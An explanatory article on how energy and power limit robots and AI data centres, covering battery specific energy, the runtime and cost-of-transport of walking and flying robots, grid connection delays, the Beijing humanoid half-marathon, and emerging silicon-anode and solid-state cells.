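# Energy and Power Limits on Robots and AI Hardware

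## How energy and power can limit a machine

Robots and AI systems run on electricity. A mobile robot usually carries its supply in a lithium-ion battery, the type also used in phones and electric cars. The large AI models behind chatbots run on specialised chips in data centres, large halls of computers powered by the public grid or by generators on site. The factories that make the robots and chips also need electricity, along with fuel for heat and transport. Energy supplies are limited, which limits what the robots, data centres and factories can do.

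People disagree about how strictly energy and power limit machines. Some engineers and journalists think batteries and power plants now limit the progress of robots and AI more than software or chips do, and some people go further and see the shortage of energy as a reason not to fear powerful machines. Others see energy as just another expense, which anyone who can afford the machines can also afford. Much of this argument depends on numbers, and people easily get it wrong because they confuse energy with power.

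### Energy and power

Energy is the capacity to do work, such as lifting a weight, heating water or flipping a switch inside a chip. Its unit is the joule, about what it takes to lift a 100-gram apple by one metre. Power is the rate at which a machine uses or supplies energy, and its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. In *The balance sheet*, a chapter of a book on sustainable energy, the physicist David MacKay compares energy to a volume of water and power to the flow from a tap. A tap that trickles at one litre a minute and a generous one at ten litres a minute can fill the same jug, but the trickle takes ten times as long. Electricity follows the same rule:

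energy = power × time

The joule is too small for most purposes, so engineers measure energy in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is one watt for one hour, or 3,600 joules. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 Wh in five hours. The prefixes kilo, mega, giga and tera are each a thousand times larger than the last, so a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts.

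MacKay's toaster example shows why the distinction between energy and power matters. A toaster draws about 1 kW, so a million toasters running for one hour use the same energy, one gigawatt-hour, as a thousand toasters running for a thousand hours. But the million toasters need a nuclear power station, while the thousand could run on a generator the size of a shipping container.

Here are some familiar powers, rounded hard, with the energy each would add up to over a full day.

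| | Power | Energy over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 50 W | 1.2 kWh |
| Resting person | 80 W | 2 kWh |
| Kettle | 2 kW | 48 kWh |
| Car engine near full throttle | 100 kW | 2,400 kWh |
| Large power station | 1 GW | 24 million kWh |

The figure for a person is calculated from oxygen use. A 70 kg adult at rest consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, according to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy needs. The body releases roughly 20 joules for each millilitre, which gives a little over 80 W. The laptop and kettle figures come from *Electricity Basics*, an online guide that puts laptops at 30 to 60 W. BuildingGreen, a publisher on sustainable construction, gives 100 kW for a medium-sized car, though cruising takes far less. A typical nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW, according to Mueller's *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (2021).

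*How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?*, from the U.S. Department of Energy, equates a gigawatt with the output of 1.887 million solar panels or 294 large wind turbines. Those counts assume full output, which panels and turbines can't sustain because sunlight and wind vary. The Energy Institute, a professional body, expects a 10 MW offshore turbine to produce about 44,000 MWh a year, about half of what it would produce running at full output all year. Engineers therefore distinguish a site's power capacity, in gigawatts, from the energy it supplies or uses in a year, in terawatt-hours.

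Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as low-temperature heat, which has little further use and which the machine must shed to avoid overheating. Converting energy from one form to another also wastes some of it. MacKay puts a fossil-fuel power station at about 40% efficiency, so it burns about 2.5 kWh of fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it generates.

### What a kilogram can hold, and how fast it can deliver

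A machine that walks or flies has to carry its energy supply, so the supply's weight matters more than it does for a machine on a mains cable. Specific energy, the energy in each kilogram of battery or fuel, is measured in watt-hours per kilogram and governs how long the machine can run. Specific power, the power each kilogram of the source can deliver, is measured in watts per kilogram and governs how hard the machine can work at one moment.

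| Store | Specific energy | One kilogram would run a 50 W laptop for |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion cells | about 250 Wh/kg | 5 hours |
| Body fat | about 11,000 Wh/kg | 9 days |
| Petrol | about 13,000 Wh/kg | 11 days |

These figures are rounded, and the running times ignore losses. Standard lithium-ion cells store about 160 to 300 Wh/kg, and speciality cells up to 450. A finished battery pack stores less per kilogram than its cells because the casing and wiring add weight. The body fat entry uses the 39.5 megajoules per kilogram that Chow and Hall (2008) use for pure fat in *The Dynamics of Human Body Weight Change*. Living fat tissue also contains water and protein. *A systemic challenge in dietetics* gives it as about 85% fat and 3,500 kilocalories a pound, or roughly 9,000 Wh/kg. The petrol figure excludes the weight of the oxygen needed to burn it, which an engine takes from the air.

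Petrol stores about fifty times as much energy per kilogram as a battery. The gap narrows in use because engines waste most of their fuel's heat, while electric motors waste little. If an engine converts a quarter of that heat into motion and an electric drive converts 90% of its stored energy, a kilogram of petrol yields about 3,250 Wh of useful work and a kilogram of cells about 225 Wh. Petrol's advantage is then about fourteen to one, which is still very large for a machine that has to lift its own energy supply.

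A system can store a lot of energy but deliver little power. Ten kilograms of body fat hold about 110 kWh, more than the battery of most electric cars and enough to meet a resting person's needs for about eight weeks. Yet a healthy adult sprinting on a bicycle peaks at around 900 W, less than half of what a kettle draws. Supercapacitors, which store charge on the surface of their plates, hold less than 10 Wh/kg but can release it in seconds. Lithium-ion cells fall in between, and manufacturers can trade energy capacity for power when designing them. Some designs deliver a few watts per kilogram and others deliver thousands.

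### Five things that energy might limit

"Energy limits robots" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The most familiar limit is runtime, which equals stored energy divided by average power. A machine that averages 500 W on a 1 kWh battery stops after two hours. A larger battery adds less runtime than its extra capacity suggests, because the machine uses part of the extra energy to carry the extra weight.

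How hard the machine can work at any moment depends on how fast the battery can safely deliver energy and how much power the motors and cooling can handle. If the same 1 kWh battery can safely discharge in six minutes, it supplies 10 kW during that time, about the power of a small motorcycle. A short running time therefore doesn't mean a machine is weak, since one built for bursts of high power may drain its battery quickly.

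Power also limits computation. A chip uses some energy for each operation, so the number of operations per second equals the power supply divided by the energy per operation. More efficient chips can do more operations with the same power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, a fixed power supply runs twice as much computation after about two years. A robot can also have some of its computation done in a data centre and receive the results over a network, so the energy for that computation comes from the grid instead of the robot's battery.

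The number of machines that can run at once depends less on the battery in each one than on the power plants that supply them. That number is the available power divided by the average draw per machine, so 1 GW could run two million 500 W machines, before charging losses. The same calculation applies to AI models, which share a worldwide data-centre capacity that Epoch AI estimated at about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

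Finally, energy limits how fast the stock of machines can grow. Every machine has an embodied energy, the energy used to make it from raw materials. If that were 10 MWh for a robot (a figure chosen for easy arithmetic), a gigawatt of spare power would be enough to build nearly 900,000 robots in a year. Power sources have an embodied energy as well. A solar panel must run for some time, its energy payback time, to generate as much energy as it took to make, and an industry powered only by its own panels cannot double much faster than that.

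A factory robot arm faces some of these limits but not others. It is plugged into the mains, so it doesn't run out of energy. Its strength depends on its motors and wiring, and its computer can be as large as the building allows. Energy would matter for such arms only if someone wanted hundreds of millions of them, or wanted them very quickly.

### Why a limit holds, and how long it lasts

The kind of obstacle that causes a limit also matters. For example, a company may want another gigawatt for a data centre and plan to generate it by burning natural gas.

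Physics sets the outermost limit. Burning a kilogram of gas releases a fixed amount of heat, and no heat engine can turn all of it into electricity. Current engineering sets a tighter limit, which is the efficiency of the turbines on sale today. Engineers have raised that efficiency for generations and may raise it further, but it cannot exceed the physical limit.

Price is a less rigid limit, because a buyer can often get power sooner by paying more. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) compares two kinds of gas plant. Large combined-cycle plants, which use their exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, take 36 to 48 months from order to operation. Smaller simple-cycle turbines take 18 to 24 months, but in a handful of cases the jet-engine type cost over 50% more. Paying more can therefore shorten the wait but not eliminate it.

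Permission is the least physical of these limits. A new power plant needs both equipment and approval to connect to the grid, and the grid operator must first study whether the lines can take the added power. In 2005 the median American power plant waited less than 20 months. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* reports that the wait has since reached 55 months, and attributes data centers' trouble getting power to this backlog rather than a shortage of energy. Officials could clear the queue by changing the rules, or lengthen it on purpose, but nobody can change the heat content of gas. A company may also act before it has permission, as Elon Musk's AI company xAI did when it set up gas turbines before it had the permits for them.

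In everyday arguments, people call all of these "energy limits", so a reader who hears that AI "lacks power" may imagine a limit set by physics when the actual problem is a wait for paperwork.

### Is energy the bottleneck?

RMIT Vietnam's *The power gap* calls battery capacity the biggest obstacle for home robots, ahead of intelligence, because even advanced humanoids typically run for an hour or two and then need nearly two hours to charge. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* argues that money can now buy chips, but reliable electricity in the right place at the right time is scarce because power plants and transmission lines take years to build.

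Epoch AI, however, expects power problems to delay the building of American data centres by months, not years. It thinks gas turbines, solar panels and flexible use of the existing grid can cover much of the shortfall, and that companies will pay extra for electricity rather than leave AI chips idle, because the chips cost about ten times as much as the power to run them.

The two sides are closer on the facts than their headlines suggest. Live Science quotes the business scholar Sampsa Samila, who says that the overall supply of energy is not what is short, and Epoch AI accepts that getting power is a real difficulty. They part over how much a delay matters and how far people can get round it. A useful test has to cover both points: **an energy limit is meaningful if it stops a capability, or delays it long enough to matter, after allowing for cheap workarounds.**

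How long a delay must be to limit a company depends on how fast the rest of its industry is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the power capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that pace continues, a company that loses six months falls behind by a factor of about 1.5, and one that waits in a 55-month queue falls behind by a factor of 45.

Whether a workaround is cheap should be judged against the cost of the whole project. If chips cost ten times as much as power, tripling the price of electricity raises their combined cost by 18%. A workaround may not need a new power plant. Grids have spare capacity except at peak demand, and a data centre that cuts its draw during peaks can use that capacity the rest of the time. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a Duke report's conclusion that roughly 100 GW of new data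 centres could join American grids in the near term with no new power supply.

Suppose a household wants a humanoid robot on duty all day, but the robot takes as long to charge as it can work on a charge. Buying a second robot to take over during charging would double the cost. The battery is therefore a meaningful limit for that household, unless a spare battery pack or a long cable could keep one robot working.

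## What sets the running time of walking and flying robots

A robot's running time is its battery's usable energy divided by its average power draw. The usable energy is a little less than the capacity on the label, and designers often allow 10 to 20% for the difference. Full discharge damages lithium-ion cells, so the electronics shut the robot down before the battery is empty. The battery also loses some energy as internal heat when the robot draws a lot of power at once.

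Dividing a robot's battery energy by its running time gives its average power, which makers publish less readily than battery size or running time. RoboCup's *Hardware specifications for HRT* (2026) describes a 20 kg humanoid, one metre tall, for the RoboCup robot football competition. Its battery is rated at 24 volts and 5 amp-hours, or 120 Wh, and it walks for an hour at 0.5 m/s, so it averages at most 120 W, or 6 W per kilogram.

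### Where a walking robot's power goes

A walking robot uses power to move along, to hold its posture, to lift things and to run electronics that stay on whatever it is doing:

P = P_move + P_hold + P_lift + P_0

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X2-N*, measured the total power drawn from the battery of a 30.7 kg humanoid whose feet turn into wheels. Standing still, the robot drew 74 W, while its joints produced less than half a watt of mechanical power. The 74 W went to the computer, the radio, the motor-control boards and the current in the motors that held the body up. Walking raised the total to between 128 and 173 W. At the most economical walking setting, the power needed to stand still made up more than half of the total.

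A robot uses energy to hold a posture even when nothing moves, because its electric motors need current to produce turning force, and that current heats their windings. The heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the load on a motionless joint roughly quadruples the heat. When X2-N rolled on its wheels with bent knees, it drew 12 to 18 W more than with straight knees, because straight legs carry weight through their structure. The four-legged Unitree GO1 uses four times as much energy standing as lying down, according to *Cellular-enabled Collaborative Robots Planning and Operations for Search-and-Rescue Scenarios* (2024).

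Many robotics papers count only mechanical work, which they calculate from torque multiplied by joint speed. That product is zero when a joint is still, even if the motor is heating up, so *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) excludes standing from its energy comparison. Moving joints also lose energy. In *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, Deniz, Vega and Parsons (2026) found that, in one humanoid arm with seven joints, heat in the windings was the largest loss at the elbow and one shoulder joint, while friction was the largest at the other five.

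Lifting adds little to a humanoid robot's average power use. Agility Robotics' warehouse humanoid Digit can carry 35 pounds, about 16 kg. Raising that load by one metre takes 157 joules, so a robot that did it every 30 seconds would do about 5 W of useful work. If its motors wasted two-thirds of the energy, the battery would supply about 16 W. The robot also has to raise its own arms and torso, but the total is still small compared with the power it uses to walk and stand.

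Lifting does raise peak power. *Stair Climbing Stabilization of the HRP-4 Humanoid Robot using Whole-body Admittance Control* (2018) describes a 40 kg humanoid whose motors kept switching off partway up a step. Its power supply was limited to 5 amps, but the robot needed as many as 13, for a peak of about 750 W. More stored energy would not have helped. The same paper reports that Honda's 50 kg ASIMO drew 600 to 900 W whenever its motors were on, and about 1,000 W on stairs. ASIMO used about three times as much power per kilogram as X2-N does when walking.

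Some of the improvement since then comes from software. *ECO* (2026) describes how to train a walking controller under a fixed limit on energy use. On a small humanoid called BRUCE, the trained controller kept motor power near 2.5 W, about a sixth of what a conventional planning controller used and less than half of what an ordinary learned controller used. Such savings apply only to the motors, though. If X2-N halved the power that walking adds, its total would fall from 128 W to about 101 W, and it would run only about a quarter longer.

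### Cost of transport

To compare machines of different sizes and speeds, engineers use the cost of transport:

cost of transport = P / (m g v)

The cost of transport is P/(mgv), where P is the power, m the mass, v the speed and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². It equals the energy used per metre divided by the machine's weight, so it has no units. A machine with a cost of transport of 1 uses as much energy to travel one metre as it would need to lift itself one metre with no losses.

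Passive walkers are simple legged mechanisms without motors that walk down a gentle incline as gravity swings their legs forward. The slope determines their cost of transport. On a slope that falls one metre in twenty, gravity supplies energy equal to a twentieth of the walker's weight times the distance, so the cost of transport is 0.05. Engineers have since added small motors to these machines so that they can walk on level ground. One experimental robot, Ranger, reached 0.19, which *Zippy* (2025) notes is lower than the figure for human walking.

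A person uses about 80 W at rest and roughly three and a half times as much, or 280 W, when walking at 1.3 m/s. For a 70 kg adult, this gives a cost of transport of about 0.3.

| Walker | Cost of transport | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|
| Passive walker on a 1-in-20 slope | 0.05 | Gravity |
| Ranger, at its best | 0.19 | Electricity |
| Person | about 0.3 | Food |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 0.44–0.58 | Mechanical work at the joints only |
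| RoboCup's HRT | about 1.2 | Whole battery |
| X2-N on foot | 1.0–1.7 | Everything drawn from the battery |
| X2-N on wheels, straight knees | 0.3–0.7 | Everything drawn from the battery |

The G1 figures, from *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026), look better than X2-N's partly because they leave out the energy lost as heat in the motors and used by the electronics. To move a kilogram one metre, current humanoids draw roughly three to six times as much energy from the battery as a person uses.

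Some of this excess comes from how the robots walk. Older humanoids kept their weight over their feet at every moment, so they walked stiffly with bent knees, and their motors worked throughout the stride. Scientific American's *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot* contrasts them with machines that let springs and swinging legs do part of the work. People push off with the ankle, which supplies 40 to 50% of the positive power at their leg joints and stores some energy in elastic tendons. In the simulated G1, the ankle supplied only 5 to 11%. Choi and colleagues gave the robot an imaginary downhill slope early in training and then removed it. Combined with human motion data, this lowered the real robot's cost of transport in forward walking by 16%, from 0.52 to 0.44. Without the motion data, the reduction was 4.5%, within the variation between trials.

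Slowness accounts for much of the rest. The fixed electronics use the same power at any speed, so a slow robot spreads that power over fewer metres:

total cost of transport = cost of moving + P_0 / (m g v)

X2-N's fastest walking command was 1.0 m/s, but its energy figures imply that it walked at about 0.35 m/s. At that speed, the 74 W it uses standing still adds 0.70 to its cost of transport, which totals 1.65. At a true 1 m/s, the same 74 W would add only 0.25. The GO1 measurements fit this pattern, since walking added 53 W at 0.5 m/s, 109 W at 1 m/s and 211 W at 2 m/s, or about 106 joules per metre each time. Walking faster therefore takes such a robot farther on a charge, although it drains the battery sooner.

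### Why each extra kilogram of battery adds less

The obvious way to run longer is to carry more battery. Let m_b be the mass of the battery and m_0 the mass of everything else, and let e be the usable energy per kilogram of battery. If moving and holding up each kilogram takes a power p, and the electronics take a fixed P_0, the running time is

T = e·m_b / (p(m_0 + m_b) + P_0)

The battery's mass appears both above and below the division sign, so the gain from each added kilogram shrinks as the battery grows.

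A hypothetical robot weighs 50 kg without its battery, and its electronics draw a constant 100 W. Walking takes another 5 W per kilogram, a cost of transport of about 0.5 at 1 m/s. The battery holds 200 usable Wh/kg.

| Battery | Energy | Average power | Running time | Gain from one more kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 1 kWh | 375 W | 2.7 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10 kg | 2 kWh | 400 W | 5.0 hours | 26 minutes |
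| 20 kg | 4 kWh | 450 W | 8.9 hours | 21 minutes |
| 40 kg | 8 kWh | 550 W | 14.5 hours | 14 minutes |

The running time cannot exceed e/p, here 40 hours, however large the battery, because a robot near that limit is almost all battery and uses nearly all its energy to carry it. To walk for 24 hours on one charge, this robot would need 105 kg of battery, about twice the weight of the rest of its body.

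But the returns diminish slowly at first. Going from a 5 kg battery to a 10 kg one nearly doubles the running time, so battery weight alone can't explain why so many humanoids stop after two hours. Their batteries are small. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Near Commercialization as Solid-State Batteries Advance* (2026) reports that most hold less than 2 kWh and attributes this to the limited energy of standard lithium-ion cells and the lack of spare space and weight in a human-shaped body. A heavier battery also requires stronger joints and a stiffer frame, which the formula leaves out, and a heavier robot does more damage when it falls on someone. A designer who cared mainly about endurance could make these compromises differently.

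### Hovering

A hovering drone is in a much worse position, because it must work continuously just to stay up. Its propellers hold it in the air by throwing air downwards. The upward force equals the mass of air they move each second times the speed they give it, and air that moves faster also passes through in greater quantity, so the force rises with the square of the speed. Supporting four times the weight therefore takes air moving twice as fast. Power is force times speed, so it rises as weight multiplied by the square root of weight. For an ideal rotor,

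P = (m g)^(3/2) / √(2ρA)

where ρ is the density of the air and A the area the propellers sweep. A larger area lowers the power, which is why efficient drones have big, slow propellers.

Dividing the battery's energy by this power gives a flight time proportional to

m_b / (m_0 + m_b)^(3/2)

A hovering craft's flight time is proportional to m_b/(m_0 + m_b)^(3/2), where m_b is the mass of the battery and m_0 is the mass of everything else on board. As battery mass increases, flight time rises at first and then falls. At the peak, a small increase in m_b raises the numerator and denominator by the same percentage, so 1/m_b = 3/(2(m_0 + m_b)), and hence m_b = 2m_0. The craft therefore stays up longest when its battery weighs twice as much as everything else on board.

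One example is a drone that weighs 1 kg without its battery and has four propellers, each 25 cm across. We assume that it needs twice the ideal power because of losses and that its battery again holds 200 usable Wh/kg.

| Battery | Hovering power | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 163 W | 37 minutes |
| 1 kg | 251 W | 48 minutes |
| 2 kg | 460 W | 52 minutes |
| 4 kg | 991 W | 48 minutes |

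Flight time increases so little near its peak that the second kilogram of battery adds only four minutes. Designers usually choose a battery well below the size that would maximize flight time, since a heavier drone needs larger motors, handles worse, costs more and has less lift left for a camera.

With the half-kilogram battery, the drone uses about 109 W per kilogram of its total weight, around twenty times what X2-N uses to walk. Manufacturers of consumer camera drones typically advertise flight times of 30 to 45 minutes in good conditions, but wind, cold or a payload shortens them. Fixed-wing drones often fly for an hour or more. A wing that produces ten times as much lift as drag lets an aircraft fly with thrust equal to a tenth of its weight, a mechanical cost of transport of 0.1, but the aircraft has to keep moving. A drone used only to watch one place can land on a roof and switch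 off its propellers, and its endurance then depends on how much power its camera and radio use.

### What current humanoids manage

Published running times for humanoids are hard to compare because they refer to different activities. TrendForce lists the Unitree H1 with a 0.864 kWh battery and less than four hours of static operation, while Humanoid Hub, an unofficial catalogue, lists 1.5 to 2 hours for the same battery. Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 has a battery with almost three times the capacity, and TrendForce says it lasts about two hours in motion. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, reported in July 2026 that Digit's battery lasts four hours. AgiBot's catalogue lists four hours or more for its 150 kg G1, which is a different robot from the Unitree G1.

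| Robot | Battery | Running time | Activity | Average power implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1 | 0.864 kWh | under 4 hours | Static | over 216 W |
| Unitree H1 | 0.864 kWh | 1.5–2 hours | Not stated | 430–580 W |
| Tesla Optimus Gen 2 | 2.3 kWh | about 2 hours | Moving | about 1,150 W |
| Agility Digit | Not stated | 4 hours | Not stated | – |
| AgiBot G1 | Not stated | 4 hours or more | Not stated | – |
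| RoboCup's HRT | 0.12 kWh | 1 hour | Walking at 0.5 m/s | 120 W |

The last column is the battery's full labeled capacity divided by the running time, so it slightly overstates the power of robots that keep some charge in reserve.

The share of time a robot spends moving can affect its running time more than the size of its battery does. *ToddlerBot* (2025), which presents a small open-source research humanoid, allows 15 W for the computer and camera and 60 W for the motors, so an hour of continuous walking takes 75 Wh. In the laboratory, where the robot walks only some of the time, its battery lasts three to five hours. A factory humanoid that waits for parts or sits down between jobs would also run longer, unless it had to hold a heavy box at arm's length while it waited.

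TrendForce reports that most current products run for two to four hours, and that a few, including Xpeng's IRON and EngineAI's T800, run longer with solid-state batteries, a newer type that stores more energy per kilogram.

### The Beijing half-marathon

Running is a harsher test than factory work. In April 2026, more than 100 teams entered humanoids in a half-marathon in Beijing. Lightning, a robot from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). The winner of the first race, a year earlier, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Only 6 of the 21 robots in that first race finished (Smithsonian magazine, *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*, 2026).

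The course was 21.0975 km long and included more than ten types of terrain, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Lightning averaged 25.1 km/h and beat the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished faster, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but the scoring rules favoured robots that steered themselves. Lightning hit a barricade near the end, fell, and needed people to help it up.

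The published figures are not enough to calculate how much energy the run took. 快科技's *荣耀晒闪电机器人最新战报* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Lightning's height (169 cm), effective leg length (95 cm) and peak joint torque (400 newton-metres), but not its mass or battery capacity. An 80 kg figure in coverage of Honor's robots is for a different model, whose top speed Live Science gives as 4 km/h.

Basic Tutorials' *HONOR D1*, named after the robot's model, gives Lightning a range of more than ten kilometres per battery and mentions a quick-change system. Caixin's *Chinese-Built Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026) describes two batteries that can be changed without switching the robot off. Lightning covers ten kilometres in 24 minutes at its average speed. If its range per battery is not much more than ten kilometres, it needed two batteries' worth of energy for the race, which it could have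 carried from the start or picked up on the way. None of these accounts reports a battery change during the race.

Keeping the motors cool may have been harder than supplying enough energy. In *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (Scientific American, 2026), Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, says that motors have long been good enough for short runs, but that over longer ones "the cooling is the bottleneck". Lightning cools its motors by pumping liquid past them. Its light shins and feet also reduce the energy it loses each time a foot hits the ground. In August, Honor announced that the robot had run 100 metres in 9.32 seconds and reached a peak of 14.5 m/s, so a robot that empties a battery in under an hour can still outrun any person in a short chase.

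The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks dismissed the race as a publicity stunt, partly because the robots ran a route mapped in advance with support crews behind them. Brooks was talking about intelligence and safety, but the crews also matter for endurance, because a robot with people nearby to supply fresh batteries is much less limited by energy than one on its own.

### Covering a 24-hour shift

Most employers need a job done for 24 hours rather than one robot that runs the whole time, and they can keep the job going in several ways without a bigger battery.

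If each robot has to stop while it charges, the number of robots needed to keep one position filled is

robots per position = 1 + charging time ÷ running time

When batteries are swapped, only the empty battery has to stay at the charger, so the same formula, rounded up, gives the number of batteries each robot needs.

| Running time | Charging time | Robots per position, without swapping | Batteries per robot, with swapping | Swaps in 24 hours |
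|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 30 minutes | 1.125 | 2 | 6 |

Across a fleet, 1.125 robots per position means nine robots for every eight positions. If a swap takes three minutes, a robot with a two-hour battery loses 36 minutes a day, or 2.5% of its time. According to TrendForce, Digit and Apptronik's Apollo can accept a new battery without rebooting, so they can work almost around the clock. The 50 kg robot in the worked example would need 105 kg of battery to last the day on one charge. With swapping, it could do the same work with two 10 kg batteries if each recharged within five hours.

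Fast charging achieves much the same with fewer spare parts, but the charger needs more power. Before losses, charging a 2 kWh battery in two hours takes 1 kW, while charging it in 15 minutes takes 8 kW, about as much as four kettles. Charging this quickly also heats the cells and wears them out sooner. Replacing batteries more often may still cost the owner less than leaving the robot idle.

A power cable removes the battery's limit on running time. Running Man, a 386-pound humanoid that came second in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, drew 10 kW through a thick cable in its laboratory. At 200 Wh/kg, each hour at that power would require 50 kg of batteries. Drones can also hover on a cable for as long as the ground supply and the motors last. But cables limit a robot's reach and can tangle, so they are better suited to working in one place than to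 climbing stairs.

Wheels help most where the floor is flat. At its fastest setting, X2-N drew 111 W rolling with straight knees and 173 W walking, so rolling would lengthen its running time by a little over half. The gain in distance would be far larger, because the robot also rolled about three times as fast as it walked. On a 500 Wh battery it could roll about 18 km but walk only 3.5 km, or nearly 6 km at its most efficient walking setting. To stay stable, DRC-Hubo+, the robot that won the DARPA contest, knelt and drove on wheels at its knees and feet wherever the ground allowed.

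For an employer that uses robots inside a building, batteries are a running cost and a modest nuisance. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Tech Briefs that safety would matter most for warehouse humanoids over the next five years and that battery life was secondary. Agility's robots still work in areas closed off from people, and a better battery would not change that.

A robot that must return to its base to recharge can travel only half its range before turning back. X2-N with a 500 Wh battery could therefore walk less than 3 km from its base, even on flat ground and with no energy reserved for work at its destination. To go further, it would need a vehicle to carry it, charged batteries stored along the route, or someone willing to let it plug in.

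## Portable power beyond today's batteries

A battery that stores twice the energy in the same weight doubles a robot's running time, without the diminishing returns of adding more battery. So it matters a good deal how far specific energy can rise and whether another source could do better.

### What sets a lithium-ion cell's specific energy

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, layers of material that can absorb lithium. Charging drives lithium ions out of the cathode, usually an oxide of nickel, manganese and cobalt, and into the anode, usually graphite. When the cell discharges, the ions go back and electrons flow through the robot's circuits. The energy is the charge that moves, multiplied by the voltage:

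specific energy = charge × voltage ÷ mass

An amp-hour is the charge that one amp carries in one hour. Storing it takes about 5 grams of cathode and 2.7 grams of graphite. At 3.6 volts, those 7.7 grams store 3.6 Wh, or about 470 Wh/kg. The metal foils, the electrolyte (the liquid that the ions travel through) and the casing store no energy, and their weight brings a good finished cell down to 250 to 300 Wh/kg.

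Silicon can hold nearly ten times as much lithium per gram as graphite, which cuts the anode to about 0.3 grams. The voltage drops slightly, to about 3.4 volts, and the two electrodes together store about 640 Wh/kg. This is little more than a third better than with graphite, because the cathode made up most of the weight. Even a weightless anode would leave the limit at 720 Wh/kg before counting any foil or casing, so going much beyond that requires a different cathode.

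### Silicon anodes

Silicon swells to more than three times its volume as it fills with lithium. The resulting stress can damage the anode and shorten the battery's life, according to Electronics For You's *Silicon Anode Cell Reaches 500 Wh/kg On Standard Lines*. Amprius' *Product Portfolio* (2026), the catalogue of a Californian maker of silicon-anode cells, gives an idea of how long such cells last. It counts the cycles, each one full charge and discharge, until a cell has lost a fifth of its capacity.

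| Amprius cell | Cycles | Continuous power |
|---|---|---|
| 257 Wh/kg (preliminary) | 900 | 2,600 W/kg |
| 315 Wh/kg | 1,400 | 930 W/kg |
| 390 Wh/kg | 500 | 2,300 W/kg |
| 400 Wh/kg | 300 | 390 W/kg |
| 450 Wh/kg (preliminary) | 150 | 440 W/kg |

The values in the power column are slightly too high because they multiply the maximum continuous current by the nominal voltage. The 450 Wh/kg cell also had the gentlest test, with each discharge taking five hours, and its figure excludes the weight of the external clamp it needs. The 390 Wh/kg cell doesn't follow the trade-off between energy and power seen in the other cells, so that trade-off depends partly on design.

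A factory robot with two swappable batteries might cycle each one three times a day. At that rate, the 450 Wh/kg cells would wear out in 50 days and the 315 Wh/kg cells in about 15 months. Cycle life matters much less for a military drone that may fly only a few dozen times.

Amprius's newest cell, SiCore 500, is rated at 500 Wh/kg. In a presentation for NASA, Amprius (2024) already listed example cells of up to 460 Wh/kg. According to Electronics For You, the company had also reached 500 Wh/kg before with specialised processes, but can now do so on ordinary battery-making equipment and expected to start selling the cell in the last quarter of 2026. Recent progress has therefore been more in manufacturing than in specific energy. Customers don't always wait for better chemistry. Enovix, another silicon-anode company, won its large drone order with a conventional battery, according to the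 headline of The Information's *Enovix Went Conventional to Land Its Big Drone Deal*.

Low power matters most in a small pack. Walking, balancing and lifting use many motors at once, and a pack built only for energy may fail to hold its voltage during those bursts (Hawkins, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Batteries*). *Robot Joints, Lunar Nights, and the Fine Print* (Taylor, 2026) gives a design example with a 3 kW peak. A 1 kWh pack of the 450 Wh/kg cells could supply only about 2 kW in short pulses, while a 2 kWh pack could supply 4 kW. Using better cells to make the battery lighter may therefore leave the robot short of power, but using them to store more energy at the same weight probably won't.

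### Semi-solid and solid-state cells

A solid-state cell replaces the liquid electrolyte with a solid one, and a semi-solid or quasi-solid cell keeps some liquid. Although the solid is no lighter than the liquid, it may raise specific energy, mainly by allowing an anode of pure lithium metal, which in a liquid tends to grow needles that short-circuit the cell. Most solid electrolytes are also harder to ignite, which is useful in a battery inside a robot's chest.

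Space Daily's *A 2025 solid-state lithium–sulfur study hit about 505 Wh/kg* (2026) reports 604 Wh/kg for a quasi-solid laboratory cell from Tsinghua University. The Chinese carmaker NIO has offered a semi-solid car battery since 2024, with cells of about 360 Wh/kg.

All-solid cells are further from sale. *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CATL, the largest maker of car batteries, is aiming for 500 Wh/kg, with small-scale production in 2027 and mass production around 2030. The solid parts have to stay pressed together while the electrodes swell and shrink, and CATL has not fully solved this. In June its chief executive, Robin Zeng, put the technology at level four on a scale of one to nine.

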